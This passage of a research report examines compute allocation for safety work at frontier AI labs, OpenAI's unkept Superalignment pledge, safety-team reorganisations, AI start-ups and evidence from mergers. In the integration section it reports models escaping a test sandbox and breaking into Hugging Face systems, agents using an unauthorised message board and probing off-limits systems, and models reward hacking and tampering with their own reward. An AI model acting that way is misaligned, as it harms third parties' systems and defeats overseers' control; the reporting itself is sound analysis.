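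The table shows how much these details mattered, assuming the lab has 100 units of compute in the first year and triples its total every year. The growth rate is illustrative, though it matches Josh You's estimate for OpenAI's compute spending. Percentages in brackets are shares of the lab's total that year.

| Year | Lab's total | 20% of the current total | 20% of the first year's total | 5% of the first year's total |
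|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 20 (20%) | 5 (5%) |
| 2 | 300 | 60 | 20 (6.7%) | 5 (1.7%) |
| 3 | 900 | 180 | 20 (2.2%) | 5 (0.6%) |
| 4 | 2,700 | 540 | 20 (0.7%) | 5 (0.2%) |
| All four | 4,000 | 800 | 80 (2.0%) | 20 (0.5%) |

Someone who took the promise to mean a fifth of OpenAI's compute would have expected 800 units. If the base was the compute already in use in 2023, the wording supports either 80 units or 20, depending on whether OpenAI promised that fifth for each of the four years or spread across them.

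A fixed amount can also fall below the viability threshold. In the invented lab from the section on concentration, a convincing test took 15 units in the first year, when the lab had 100, and 45 in the second, when it had 300. An allowance of 20 units would cover the whole test in the first year but less than half of it in the second. Research on supervising the most capable models is especially exposed to this because it often needs experiments on models near the frontier, although some of it can be done with smaller ones.

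### How the promise failed

Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that the team never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Its supposedly protected allowance came out of the ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter, so it went through the same kind of process as any other team's request. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between reviews, but leaders routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, took part in the decisions.

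daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent* is a weaker source but gives a more precise figure. It summarises an investigation by The New Yorker as finding that the team got 1% to 2% of compute. According to Tech Brew, the investigation drew on memos by Sutskever and on notes that Dario Amodei took while he worked at OpenAI. Amodei had left before the team existed, so his notes can't be the source of the figure. Even if the figure is right, it wouldn't prove a breach, because the pledge can be read as making most of the compute due in the fourth year.

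Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. OpenAI didn't respond to his questions. But Leike made part of the same complaint under his own name when he resigned, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

The sources disagreed about when the compute shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members fired Sam Altman and a staff revolt brought him back. Sutskever then lost his board seat and never returned to work at OpenAI. Until then, he had led the team while also helping to supervise the chief executive, which was the closest thing the team had to an outside check. Kahn's sources said that nobody else on the team had enough influence to win arguments over compute. But one source said the shortage had existed from the start. If so, Sutskever could not get the team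 the compute OpenAI had publicly promised, even as a co-founder and board member.

Sutskever's departure became public in May 2024, and Leike resigned two days later. OpenAI then dissolved the team, ten months into its four-year budget, and reassigned the remaining members, about 25 people. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described an approach that relied more on testing models under development than on theoretical work about future ones. They may have sincerely thought this was better research, but a four-year budget gives little protection if leaders can drop it when they change their minds.

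OpenAI's leaders could also reasonably have doubted that so few people would use so much compute well. A fifth of the roughly $5 billion that Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI's research compute in 2024 would have been $1 billion, or $40 million for each of 25 people. That doubt would be a reason to release the compute gradually as the team grew, but it doesn't explain why leaders kept refusing requests for more compute when the team was far below its promised share. The team did publish an experiment in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source told Kahn that the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

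Some of the research continued after the team ended. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, estimated that the number of staff working on artificial general intelligence safety fell from about 30 to about 16 during 2024. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that some of those who stayed had moved to teams where they could do similar work. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and its scientific approach to risk.

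OpenAI could even claim that the promise is still in force until July 2027, since it was a promise to work on a problem as well as to fund a team. In the table's fourth year, 20% of the original base is only 0.7% of the lab's compute. OpenAI's ordinary safety work might already meet this version of the promise if it uses even a fraction of the 6% of research and development compute that Anthropic reported for its own safety work. Outsiders cannot tell, because OpenAI never published the base or how much compute it used for safety.

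### Safety and research under one executive

OpenAI later closed two more teams concerned with long-term risks. AGI Readiness ended in October 2024, when its leader resigned, and Mission Alignment ended in February 2026 after 16 months, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*.

In July 2026, OpenAI merged its safety and research organisations under Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, explained the change in a memo to staff, quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). He wrote that OpenAI was training models much more often and releasing them sooner, which had made safety work harder to coordinate than ever.

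Glaese reports to Chen, according to the newsletter post *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*. Chen also ranks OpenAI's research projects with Jakub Pachocki, so a dispute over chips between safety researchers and the flagship's developers would go to someone responsible for both. This reporting line may not have changed much in practice, because research executives had already turned down the Superalignment team's requests in 2023 and 2024.

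A month later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether models could cause catastrophes, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon, and designed safeguards. OpenAI denied the report and told Constantin (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026) that the team still existed and that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (ETV Bharat, 2026) carries the same statement.

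The Preparedness team's head, Dylan Scandinaro, stayed at OpenAI to work on self-improving AI, according to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*. Constantin points out that nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams each look after one kind of risk. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether several specialists under a common manager are still a team. For resources, it matters more whether these specialists kept a budget that someone could defend as a whole, and neither account covers that.

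Chen argues for integration so that safety staff can influence a model during development instead of checking it just before release. His argument gained some support that same month, when OpenAI's models escaped their isolated test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that an internal team had noticed agents using an unauthorised message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant this was. OpenAI also found in hindsight that attempts to probe off-limits systems had become more frequent during one of the training runs behind the model most responsible. Safety researchers working on that run might have caught the increase early.

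Staff with access to the main training run can intervene in ways that a separate safety team without that access cannot, even with plenty of chips. In February 2026, Anthropic staff saw signs during the training of Mythos Preview that the model was learning to earn rewards without properly doing its tasks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company discarded three days of training and changed the tasks before continuing.

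Anthropic's researchers later trained a model on 80 of the company's training environments that were open to this kind of cheating. In simulations, the model attacked outside systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model without the extra training misbehaved less. The experiment depended on material from real training runs, so an outside group would have had trouble repeating it.

The case against integration is that safety researchers lose their independent claim on resources, and with it some of their power to delay a release. If one executive is responsible for both the speed of development and its safety, she can settle conflicts between the two without anyone else hearing about them. Integration also makes a protected share of compute harder to measure. Repairing a faulty training environment makes a model both safer and more capable, so a lab could count the compute as safety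 work or as capabilities work. Research with no bearing on the next release, including much of what the Superalignment team set out to do, is likely to lose the most resources.

A lab could give safety researchers both access and independence, though, by placing them in the training teams, reserving compute for them, and having a board committee check their share.

### Whether a shock works better than a promise

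Anthropic moved far more people to protective work in 2026 than the Superalignment team ever had. The move began in early April, months before that summer's incidents, after Anthropic concluded that Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers and that the company's own use of autonomous agents had outgrown its security. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers temporarily left pretraining and reinforcement learning to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

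Also in April, Anthropic froze all changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults and reinstated them only after they were fixed.

These decisions were a response to a danger Anthropic expected, but they did not prevent the incidents it disclosed on 30 July, in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during outside evaluations. Anthropic concedes that its spring effort had overlooked evaluations. It then paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and stopped its riskier training environments for several weeks. Most of its reinforcement learning had resumed by the end of August.

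After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI delayed its frontier reinforcement learning runs. It also said it was putting significantly more compute into monitoring its models' written reasoning, but gave no figures.

In these cases, the companies moved resources much faster in response to a feared or actual failure than they did after the 2023 promise. Nobody had to argue for months that the work mattered, and the companies even delayed work on their main bet. However, the evidence comes from the companies' own accounts, and most of the known resources went to containment, monitoring and security. Blocking outbound internet traffic, for example, is necessary, but it is not research on how to control a system smarter than its developers. Delaying a training run also does not automatically mean that safety researchers get its chips.

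The effect can also wear off quickly. Anthropic designed its transfers to be temporary. OpenAI reportedly broke up its Preparedness team less than two weeks after it had linked its own models to the attack. In mid-August, its alignment teams were still going through what Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026), citing Wired, calls a messy reorganisation.

A shock may protect research for longer if it leads to a rule that the main training run must satisfy. Since its April freeze, for example, Anthropic has required every repaired environment to pass a new review before it can enter another run. A manager who understaffs the review therefore delays his own model, whereas the 2023 promise carried no such penalty. Such a rule can still weaken in practice, and Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes wrongly dismissed automatic warnings as false alarms. The rule also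 protects only the checks it requires. A lab can start its next run without knowing how people could supervise systems much smarter than themselves, so research on that question would still need its own budget.

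## Where displaced research goes

Research that loses its place in a lab may survive elsewhere. In April 2025, David Silver, then at Google DeepMind, and Richard Sutton published a paper calling for AI systems that learn mainly from their own experience and keep adapting for months or years. Less than a year later, Silver left to build such a system at his own company, Ineffable Intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. If most displaced research continued elsewhere like this, concentration inside the big labs would harm the field much less than it harms the labs.

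### Four fates of a research path

Research that loses support can move to a new company, a rival lab or a university, or it can stop. The departure of its best-known researcher doesn't show which of these happened, or even that the research had lost support. OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, for example, wrote when he left for Anthropic that he was "not leaving due to lack of support for alignment research" (Fortune, 2025).

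Showing that a research path has moved to a new company requires evidence of the same hypothesis before and after the move, and preferably some of the same people. Silver's case has both. Four of the six "cofounders" who joined him by September 2026 were former DeepMind colleagues, and three of them had worked with him on AlphaStar, which beat the best human players of the video game StarCraft II (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*).

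When researchers move to a rival lab, whether their research moves with them depends on what the new employer lets them work on. After John Jumper left Google DeepMind for Anthropic, two other AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, followed him. Part of the team seems to have moved together, but their old research has moved with them only if Anthropic gives them the compute and staff to continue it.

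*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from the firm Zeki Data on where DeepMind's researchers and advanced engineers went over twelve months. Of those who left, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, so 60% joined three companies whose AI work also centres on large language models. The figures count people rather than projects, and they rely on public information, which soon goes out of date. For example, Nolan lists Wojciech Czarnecki as chief technology officer of a company called Fundamental, but eleven days later Kahn reported that he had joined Ineffable.

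No frontier lab appears to have lost a whole programme to a university that gave the group funding, students and enough compute to continue. Silver is a professor at University College London, but he raised his money for a company. Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed also founded a company, Oak Lab, to work on continual learning, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Universities can still do some of the early work, since a model as small as LeWorldModel needs only one GPU.

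Abandonment of a research path is the hardest outcome to establish, because secret projects also produce no publications. A team may also break up because it has reached its goal. The AlphaFold2 paper has 29 authors, 13 of whom have left DeepMind. The Financial Times reported in July 2026 that the lab had reassigned most of the 29 during the previous year. Some went to projects related to Gemini, others to enzyme design, genomics, nuclear fusion or Isomorphic Labs. At least some of them are still doing the kind of science that AlphaFold made possible.

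### Five new companies

The press uses the term "neolabs" for new companies founded to build very advanced AI. Five of them have founders who left Meta, Google or OpenAI.

| Company and founders | Hypothesis | Funding | Latest known output | Relation to the main bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs (Yann LeCun) | AI should learn to predict how the physical world changes | $1.03 billion seed round | Research and partnerships, no announced product plans | Dissents |
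| Ineffable Intelligence (David Silver) | AI can discover knowledge by trial and error instead of learning it from human text | $1.1 billion seed round | None public | Dissents |
| Discovery Loop (Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals, Quoc Le) | AI can automate the cycle of proposing, running and evaluating experiments | $1.2 billion seed round | Early results, shared privately with a few companies | Mostly shares it |
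| Core Automation (Jerry Tworek) | New learning algorithms and architectures can outdo pretraining, reinforcement learning and Transformers | Sought up to $500 million in August 2026 | No product as of May 2026 | Dissents on method |
| Safe Superintelligence (Ilya Sutskever and others) | Undisclosed, though Sutskever expects progress to need new research | $7 billion to $8 billion | None public | Unclear |

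The figures for the three seed rounds come from Financial Express, Kahn and Infobae's *Jeff Dean, exjefe científico de Google, recaudó USD 1.200 millones* (2026). The other two figures are less certain. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) puts Safe Superintelligence's total at $7 billion, but Xataka's *Mientras miramos hacia OpenAI y Anthropic, la auténtica revolución de la IA* lists rounds of $1 billion and $2 billion and a later $5 billion from Nvidia, which add up to $8 billion. Core Automation's figure is the amount the company hoped to raise, which Axios (2026) found in a filing with the US securities regulator. The Decoder had earlier reported a target of up to $1 billion.

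None of the five appears to have published a result that could worry the builders of a flagship model. Michael Rabbat of AMI Labs said in September that the company was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch article. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) describes late-May preprints from LeCun's circle as theoretical support for his training target, but as evidence that current models are still brittle.

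Discovery Loop says it has run more than 5,000 automatic cycles in which agents try to improve its models and infrastructure. This count does not measure how much the models or infrastructure improved. Dean also claims, without giving data, that each of the company's 43 staff is at least ten times as productive as people at other organisations he knows.

LeCun, Silver and Tworek are pursuing dissenting programmes, and Tworek wants to replace more of the current method than Silver does. The Decoder reports that Tworek's Core Automation is working on learning algorithms that go beyond both pretraining and reinforcement learning, and on architectures that scale better than Transformers.

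Discovery Loop is different because its goal is close to that of the labs its founders left. OpenAI wants to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026). Discovery Loop's founders say its agents might find an architecture that replaces the Transformer, but the company doesn't depend on this. New companies can converge on a popular idea just as large labs do. Core Automation also wants to automate its own research, as does Recursive Superintelligence, which raised $650 million, according to GV's *Recursive Superintelligence*.

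Safe Superintelligence is harder to classify because it hasn't disclosed its system's architecture. Xataka thinks the system may not be a language model of the present kind, while the Globes headline predicts a language model, but neither has much evidence. Xataka argues that Nvidia would not have invested $5 billion without being reasonably sure that the research was making progress. But Nvidia also agreed to give the company access to its Vera Rubin chips, so some of the investment may return to Nvidia as sales.

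### Whether investors fund what labs refuse

People who think exit preserves diversity rely on three premises:

1. Investors fund research that the large labs refuse.
2. Founders can then choose their own direction.
3. Large labs copy whatever succeeds.

The field stays diverse if investors fund displaced research and founders remain free to pursue it, even if no large lab ever adopts the results. If large labs do copy the results, they may eventually regain the research they gave up.

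Investors have been willing to fund unusual research. They gave LeCun's AMI Labs more than a billion dollars even though its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said that, unlike a typical start-up, it could not release a product in three months or have revenue in six. Among smaller companies, Flapping Airplanes raised $180 million to look for ways to train models on far less data, possibly without gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a model's parameters. Adaption Labs raised $50 million for models that adapt cheaply to new tasks. Its co-founder Sara Hooker told Fortune (2026) that most labs would not keep quadrupling the size of their models each year, because the architecture was becoming saturated.

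These sums are small beside the budget of a large company. Alphabet plans capital spending of $195 billion to $205 billion in 2026. At the upper figure, it would spend the equivalent of Ineffable's seed round in about two days, and of the AMI Labs, Ineffable and Discovery Loop seed rounds combined in about six. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because Alphabet's money also pays for data centres that serve cloud customers and its other products, and a start-up can rent chips instead of building data centres.

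Early tests cost far less than a training run as large as GPT-4.5's. Training V-JEPA 2's largest encoder took about 7 GPU-years, or roughly 61,000 GPU-hours. At the $1.50 to $3 an hour that Epoch AI assumed for GPT-4.5, that would cost between $90,000 and $185,000, not counting failed experiments. AMI Labs could afford thousands of such runs, but a single run the size of GPT-4.5's could use up the company's seed round at the top of Epoch AI's estimate.

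A seed round can therefore pay for a convincing small result, but probably not for a fair comparison with a flagship model. The difficulty also grows with time. Suppose, as in the invented lab, that a convincing test costs 15 units this year and the cost triples each year. A start-up with 200 units can pay for one test in each of the first three years (15 + 45 + 135 = 195). The fourth would cost 405, so the founders would have to raise more money. Costs may rise more slowly in practice, and a good early result would make fundraising much easier.

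A bigger problem for the premise is that these investors have backed famous researchers. Jordan Jacobs, whose firm Radical Ventures co-led Discovery Loop's round, called its founders "perhaps the most pedigreed AI founding team ever". Silver, LeCun and Sutskever are almost as famous. The interns who led the Next Latent and Full Bandwidth projects at Microsoft have no comparable reputation, and an investor would have trouble judging whether their idea was any good. Funding also depends on fashion, and LeBrun predicted that within six months every company would call itself a world-model company to raise money. Investors could refuse an unfashionable idea from unknown researchers for much the same reasons a lab could.

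The labs also may not have refused many of these ideas. Tworek asked OpenAI for more resources and, according to people close to him, its leaders turned him down. The other cases are less clear. Demis Hassabis told Axios in January 2026 that Google was exploring whether models can keep learning after training. Meta had employed LeCun for years. No large lab opposes automating research. In several of these cases, investors funded work that a large lab was also doing. This is useful, but it adds less diversity than funding a rejected idea.

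### How free the founders are

A founder with a billion dollars and a few dozen staff has a lot of freedom at first. AMI Labs began with about a dozen researchers and planned to have 50 within six months, according to IO+'s *Europe's $1B AI bet* (2026). If each of the 50 cost $2 million a year, a figure invented for illustration, the total would be $100 million, less than a tenth of the seed round. Compute could use up the money quickly, and the need to raise more gives investors their influence.

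Safe Superintelligence's founders promised that no commercial interest would compromise its research. The Decoder reports that even the company's investors have had only limited insight into that work. This secrecy protects the founders from interference, but it leaves investors with little except reputation to judge by when the company asks for more money. If the company releases a model soon, outsiders won't be able to tell from the release alone whether the research was ready or the investors had become impatient.

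Large companies, including Google, also supply much of the compute. Silver's Ineffable chose Google Cloud as its infrastructure partner and will use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips there (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*). Discovery Loop, which Alphabet partly owns, also gets computing capacity from Google Cloud. Google has reportedly supplied Safe Superintelligence with large numbers of TPUs. GV, Alphabet's venture capital arm, invested in both Flapping Airplanes and Recursive Superintelligence.

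These ties make the new companies less independent of Google than they look. But a cloud customer's contract may protect its compute better than OpenAI's promise protected the Superalignment team. If Google withheld chips that Silver's company had paid for, the company could sue or switch suppliers, which a researcher inside Google cannot do. Google can also use its investments to support ideas that its own research managers would not choose.

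### Colleagues, code and the way back

Researchers who leave a lab lose its training code, its data and most of their colleagues. Discovery Loop's staff spent their first days building a version control system, a distributed file system, a server scheduler and a programming tool. Few teams could do this so quickly, but Discovery Loop had Dean and Ghemawat, who had built much of Google's infrastructure. A group of learning theorists might need a year, or might never get a pipeline good enough to test their ideas fairly.

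The loss of colleagues is easier to see at AMI Labs. Even if its first dozen researchers had all been among the V-JEPA 2 paper's 29 authors, more than half of those authors would have stayed behind or gone elsewhere. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* points out that research programmes depend on trust, institutional knowledge and people who have worked together for a long time.

Some researchers return to large labs. Luke Metz left OpenAI in 2024 to join Thinking Machines, the start-up of OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati. He went back to OpenAI in early 2026 and moved to Meta in August, where he reports to Alexandr Wang (Fried, 2026, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*). Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines in the summer of 2026, the fourth co-founder to leave within a year. She said the role was taking a toll on her health. Days later, The Information reported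 that she was rejoining OpenAI to work on AI systems that improve their successors. Another start-up, Safe Superintelligence, lost its chief executive to Meta in 2025.

Researchers may leave a start-up for a higher salary, shares in a company about to be listed, or a job with fewer responsibilities, so these moves don't show that the start-ups' ideas had failed. But a start-up can keep a line of research going only while enough people stay to work on it. Metz and Weng both went back to labs built around large language models, and Weng's reported subject is close to OpenAI's main programme.

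Researchers who return to a lab could also bring new ideas. Google paid billions to hire Noam Shazeer and his team back from his start-up, according to The Indian Express, and he then helped lead Gemini's development. Rehiring people restores expertise quickly, but it is expensive and they sometimes leave again, as Shazeer did when he joined OpenAI less than two years later.

### The work left behind

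Some departures seem to have left the research intact. Google continued its experiments on learning from experience after Silver left. Zeki's figures also show DeepMind gaining ground in robotics and in machine learning for science, which doesn't suggest a general retreat from research outside Gemini.

DeepMind may have ended 2026 with more specialists in language and multimodal models than it started with, although Zeki reports a net loss. Zeki bases this on the fact that these specialists made up 19.2% of the people who left but only 15.6% of those who joined. Those percentages don't establish a fall in numbers, because DeepMind was hiring about two people for each one who left by the third quarter. If that ratio held all year, about 19 specialists would have left for every 31 who joined, though the new ones may have been less experienced.

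Little is known about what happened to the smaller projects that lost their sponsors at Google or their interns at Microsoft. Dion3 is in a better position because it is free software, which another lab can use without hiring anyone from the group.

### Whether successes come back

Labs copy a rival's success once they can see it, as DeepSeek did with OpenAI's o1 and the industry did with Google's Transformer. A dissenting start-up has to produce an equally visible success before large labs will copy it. Their managers can still doubt that a method will scale if the start-up has proved it only on a small model, and they may not know what to copy if the start-up keeps the method secret.

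All three premises also have to hold for the same idea. Suppose investors fund half of the good ideas that labs refuse, half of the funded teams keep their direction long enough to get a convincing result, and labs adopt half of those results. Only one idea in eight would return to a large lab. These proportions are invented, but most refused ideas would stay outside the large labs even if the odds at each step were fairly good.

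No former employer appears to have adopted a result that any of the five companies produced after its founders left. This is weak evidence that former employers don't copy such results, because four of the five companies are about a year old or younger. In The Indian Express' *Meet Discovery Loop, AI startup launched by Google DeepMind’s top researchers* (2026), Sundar Pichai says that Google will work with Discovery Loop on a research framework for machine learning systems, which is the closest example of adoption so far. But the two companies are largely betting on the same approach, so even a successful collaboration would reveal little about whether Google would take back an idea that contradicted its own. A better test would be whether Google trains a future Gemini with a method Silver developed at Ineffable.

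## Whether reorganisations cause the change in direction

Labs often drop lines of research within a few months of a reorganisation, but the timing alone doesn't show that the reorganisation changed the lab's direction.

### Three ways the two can be related

A reorganisation may cause the change in direction. A new manager might turn down projects the old one would have kept, even though nobody above them had asked for different research.

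A reorganisation may carry out a change in direction that senior leaders have already decided on, rather than cause it. For example, a chief executive might decide in January to concentrate on language models and merge the research groups in June to make that happen. The merger could still matter a great deal, because managers who disagree with a decision can delay it for years.

The reorganisation and the change in direction may instead share a cause, such as a rival's release, a failed model, rising costs or a coming stock market listing. A lab whose flagship model disappoints may replace its head of research and cut exploratory projects in the same week, but it might have made the same cuts under the old head.

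Dates can help separate these explanations. If a team's compute began to fall six months before a merger, the merger probably didn't start the fall, although managers may have known the merger was coming. A comparison with a similar team is better evidence. Suppose two teams at one lab have 20 units of compute each. After a bad launch, the lab moves team A to a new manager and leaves team B where it is. A year later, team A has 8 units and team B has 14. Team A lost 12 units, but team B lost 6 without moving, so the best estimate of the reorganisation's effect is a loss of 6. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

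The estimate would be wrong if the lab moved team A because it already planned to cut that team, or if team B got some of team A's chips. It would be most convincing if something unrelated to the research had determined which team moved. Outsiders don't have the figures for this comparison, so they rely mainly on the order of events.

### What came before each reorganisation

| Company | Reorganisation | Event before it |
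|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Moves AI Frontiers into Microsoft AI, September 2026 | A revised agreement with OpenAI lets Microsoft pursue general intelligence independently, October 2025 |
| OpenAI | Dissolves its separate robotics team, November 2026 | General models do well in robot tests while the company prepares for a possible listing, 2026 |
| Meta | Creates Meta Superintelligence Labs, June 2025 | Llama 4 gets a poor reception, April 2025 |
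| Google | Puts Koray Kavukcuoglu in charge of Google DeepMind, August 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Pro misses its planned release, June 2026 |
| Alibaba | Merges its model unit into a new division, June 2026 | The technical lead of its Qwen models resigns, March 2026 |

The table can't establish causes by itself, because AI companies release models so often that almost any reorganisation will follow a rival's launch or a disappointment.

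Microsoft decided to build large models about ten months before it moved AI Frontiers. In March 2026 it wrote in *Announcing Copilot leadership update* that organisational boundaries would "simply reflect system architecture and product shape", which is close to an explicit statement that structure follows strategy. Costs also played a part. According to the trade publication Capacity, Mustafa Suleyman expected the new models to make it cheaper to serve AI on the scale Microsoft would need.

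So the September move did not turn Microsoft towards scaling. It could still have ended the New York group's projects, which Microsoft Research might otherwise have kept funding. A reorganisation can carry out a company's strategy and also end a small project that nobody considered when choosing that strategy.

At OpenAI, researchers outside language models complained about compute months before the company dissolved the robotics team. Meta had moved its language models to a separate product group in 2023, two years before LeCun got a new boss. Google had probably made most of the important decisions about Gemini 4 before August. At all three companies, the change of direction began before the reorganisation, so the reorganisation probably did not start it, though it may have made the change faster or harder to reverse.

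### Alibaba and Anthropic

Junyang Lin, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen family of language models, announced his resignation without giving a reason. The Decoder's *Alibaba's chief AI developer quits, taking key team members with him* reports that several core colleagues followed him, including people responsible for coding models and post-training. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, then set up a task force on foundation models, which he led with two other executives.

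DoNews' *周靖人走下主舞台* (2026), a Chinese opinion column, lists three changes that followed: a new business group in March, a technology committee in April and a merger in June. The merger put the main model unit into a division called Token Foundry, directly under Wu. Jingren Zhou, who had taken over Qwen when Lin left, became chief scientist and was to set up an institute for frontier research. Alibaba made Dayiheng Liu head of Qwen in September, according to The Information's *Alibaba Appoints New Head of Qwen LLM Team*.

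DoNews interprets this as a turn from technical exploration to commercial returns, in which Zhou got grander titles but less power. It bases this partly on weak evidence, that Zhou no longer appeared among the speakers at Alibaba's annual conference. If the new institute gets enough compute, it could even give unusual research a sponsor outside the product line.

Research at Alibaba was short of compute before any of these changes. NDTV's *Alibaba Group's AI Head, Who Warned Of US-China Tech Gap, Steps Down* reports that Lin told a forum in Beijing in January that OpenAI devoted a massive amount of compute to next-generation research, whereas at Alibaba "just meeting delivery demands consumes most of our resources". The company had relaunched its Qwen app in November and connected it to its shopping and travel services in January. Customer demand is therefore a likely cause of both the shortage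 and the reorganisations. Lin's resignation may have prompted some of the changes, or he may have resigned because he knew that changes were coming.

Anthropic may have concentrated on scaling without any reorganisation. Dario Amodei, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Tom Brown helped write OpenAI's 2020 paper on scaling laws before they co-founded the company. They had no older laboratory to merge or sceptical chief scientist to replace. If Anthropic's research is as concentrated on scaling as that of the labs that reorganised, then reorganisation isn't necessary for this concentration, and shared causes such as competition and predictable returns become more plausible.

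Anthropic's published figures are too coarse to confirm this. More detailed figures still couldn't show what makes an older lab give up its other lines of research, because Anthropic started with one main line. Anthropic did temporarily move engineers to security work, which shows that a lab can change what people work on without reorganising.

### What mergers did to research in other industries

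The best causal evidence comes from company takeovers. *Firm Boundaries Matter* (Seru, 2014) compared companies taken over in friendly mergers with companies whose planned mergers failed. Seru read news reports on each failed merger and kept only those that seemed to fail for reasons unrelated to the target's research, such as the 1987 stock market crash. Whether a company in his sample was taken over therefore depended largely on luck. He measured the novelty of each company's research by how often later patent applications cited its patents.

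After a takeover by a company in a different line of business, novelty fell by about 60% relative to the comparison group. Targets of mergers that did not create or enlarge a conglomerate showed no such fall. The drop was larger when the buyer already moved money actively between its divisions. Seru's explanation is that researchers know more about a novel project than executives do, and may exaggerate its prospects if they fear losing their budget. Executives who expect this become reluctant to start novel projects.

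Departures were not the main reason for the fall. Many inventors left after completed mergers, but inventors left at a similar rate after failed ones. The impact of the average inventor's patents, however, fell by more than half after a completed merger. If AI labs are similar, most of the damage happens when the researchers who stay do less original work, which press reports about famous researchers leaving don't cover.

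The buyers seem to have compensated for some of the loss by forming more alliances and joint ventures, with no measurable harm to their market value or profits. Google's stake in Discovery Loop may serve a similar purpose. A working paper by Koh, Wang and You (2020) used a similar design and also found that acquired companies became less innovative. But it found conglomerates more productive in innovation than companies with a single line of business, especially when their divisions used related technologies or senior executives coordinated their research. A merger can therefore harm the research of the unit that moves while benefiting the company as a whole, which is roughly what Microsoft would have to argue about AI Frontiers.

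The explanation applies to AI labs better than the 60% figure does. OpenAI's frequent rankings, for example, give researchers good reason to fear losing resources and to oversell their ideas. But AI Frontiers and FAIR already belonged to the companies that reorganised them, and they worked in the same field as the divisions they joined. In that respect, they resemble the targets whose research did not become less novel. Citations would also be a poor measure for AI labs, because a lab that became more secretive after a merger would get fewer citations even if its research stayed as original.

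### Who controls the research budget

*R&D, organization structure, and the development of corporate technological knowledge* (Argyres and Silverman, 2004) examines how who controls research relates to the kind of inventions a company makes. In this literature, research is centralised if laboratory directors report to corporate headquarters and decentralised if they report to a division. Companies with centralised research produced inventions with a larger and broader influence on later technology. The usual explanation is that a corporate laboratory aims for results that several divisions can use, while a division pays for research on its own products.

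The 2004 study compared different companies, and those with ambitious research may simply have preferred a central laboratory. *Organizational Change and the Dynamics of Innovation* (Argyres, Rios and Silverman, 2019) therefore followed the same companies as their budgets changed. It used an annual survey of large American corporations from 1991 to 2000, which recorded the share of each research budget that came from headquarters, and kept the 96 firms that had answered often enough. When that share rose, researchers who had never patented together began to do so. Companies with better-connected inventors then drew on and influenced a wider range of technologies.

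The new collaborations accounted for only 13% to 18% of the relationship between budgets and inventions. When the share from headquarters fell, neither the collaborations nor the inventions changed much. Argyres and colleagues say they cannot establish causation, so a new strategy could have changed both the budget and the research.

By this definition, Microsoft decentralised AI Frontiers, because the group moved from the corporate research arm to a division that builds models. It also centralised the group's work in this report's sense, since fewer executives could now approve it. The 2004 results suggest that research would narrow after such a move, while the 2019 results suggest little change. OpenAI's ranking of projects is central in both senses, but the usual explanation for broad research, that leaders run many unrelated divisions needing different inventions, doesn't fit the company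 well. Most of OpenAI depends on one family of models, so research that serves the whole company will usually be research on those models.

Seru found that research was less novel where headquarters actively moved money around, which seems to point the other way. The two results are compatible if steady funding from the top encourages broad research and frequent competition for that funding discourages novelty. How often a lab reconsiders a project would then matter as much as who reconsiders it.

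### What follows the loss of a leading scientist

Reorganisations often remove a prominent researcher, and it is hard to separate the effect of losing that person from the effect of whatever made them leave. Studying deaths largely avoids this problem. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. It compared the small fields they had worked in with similar fields whose leading scientist was still alive.

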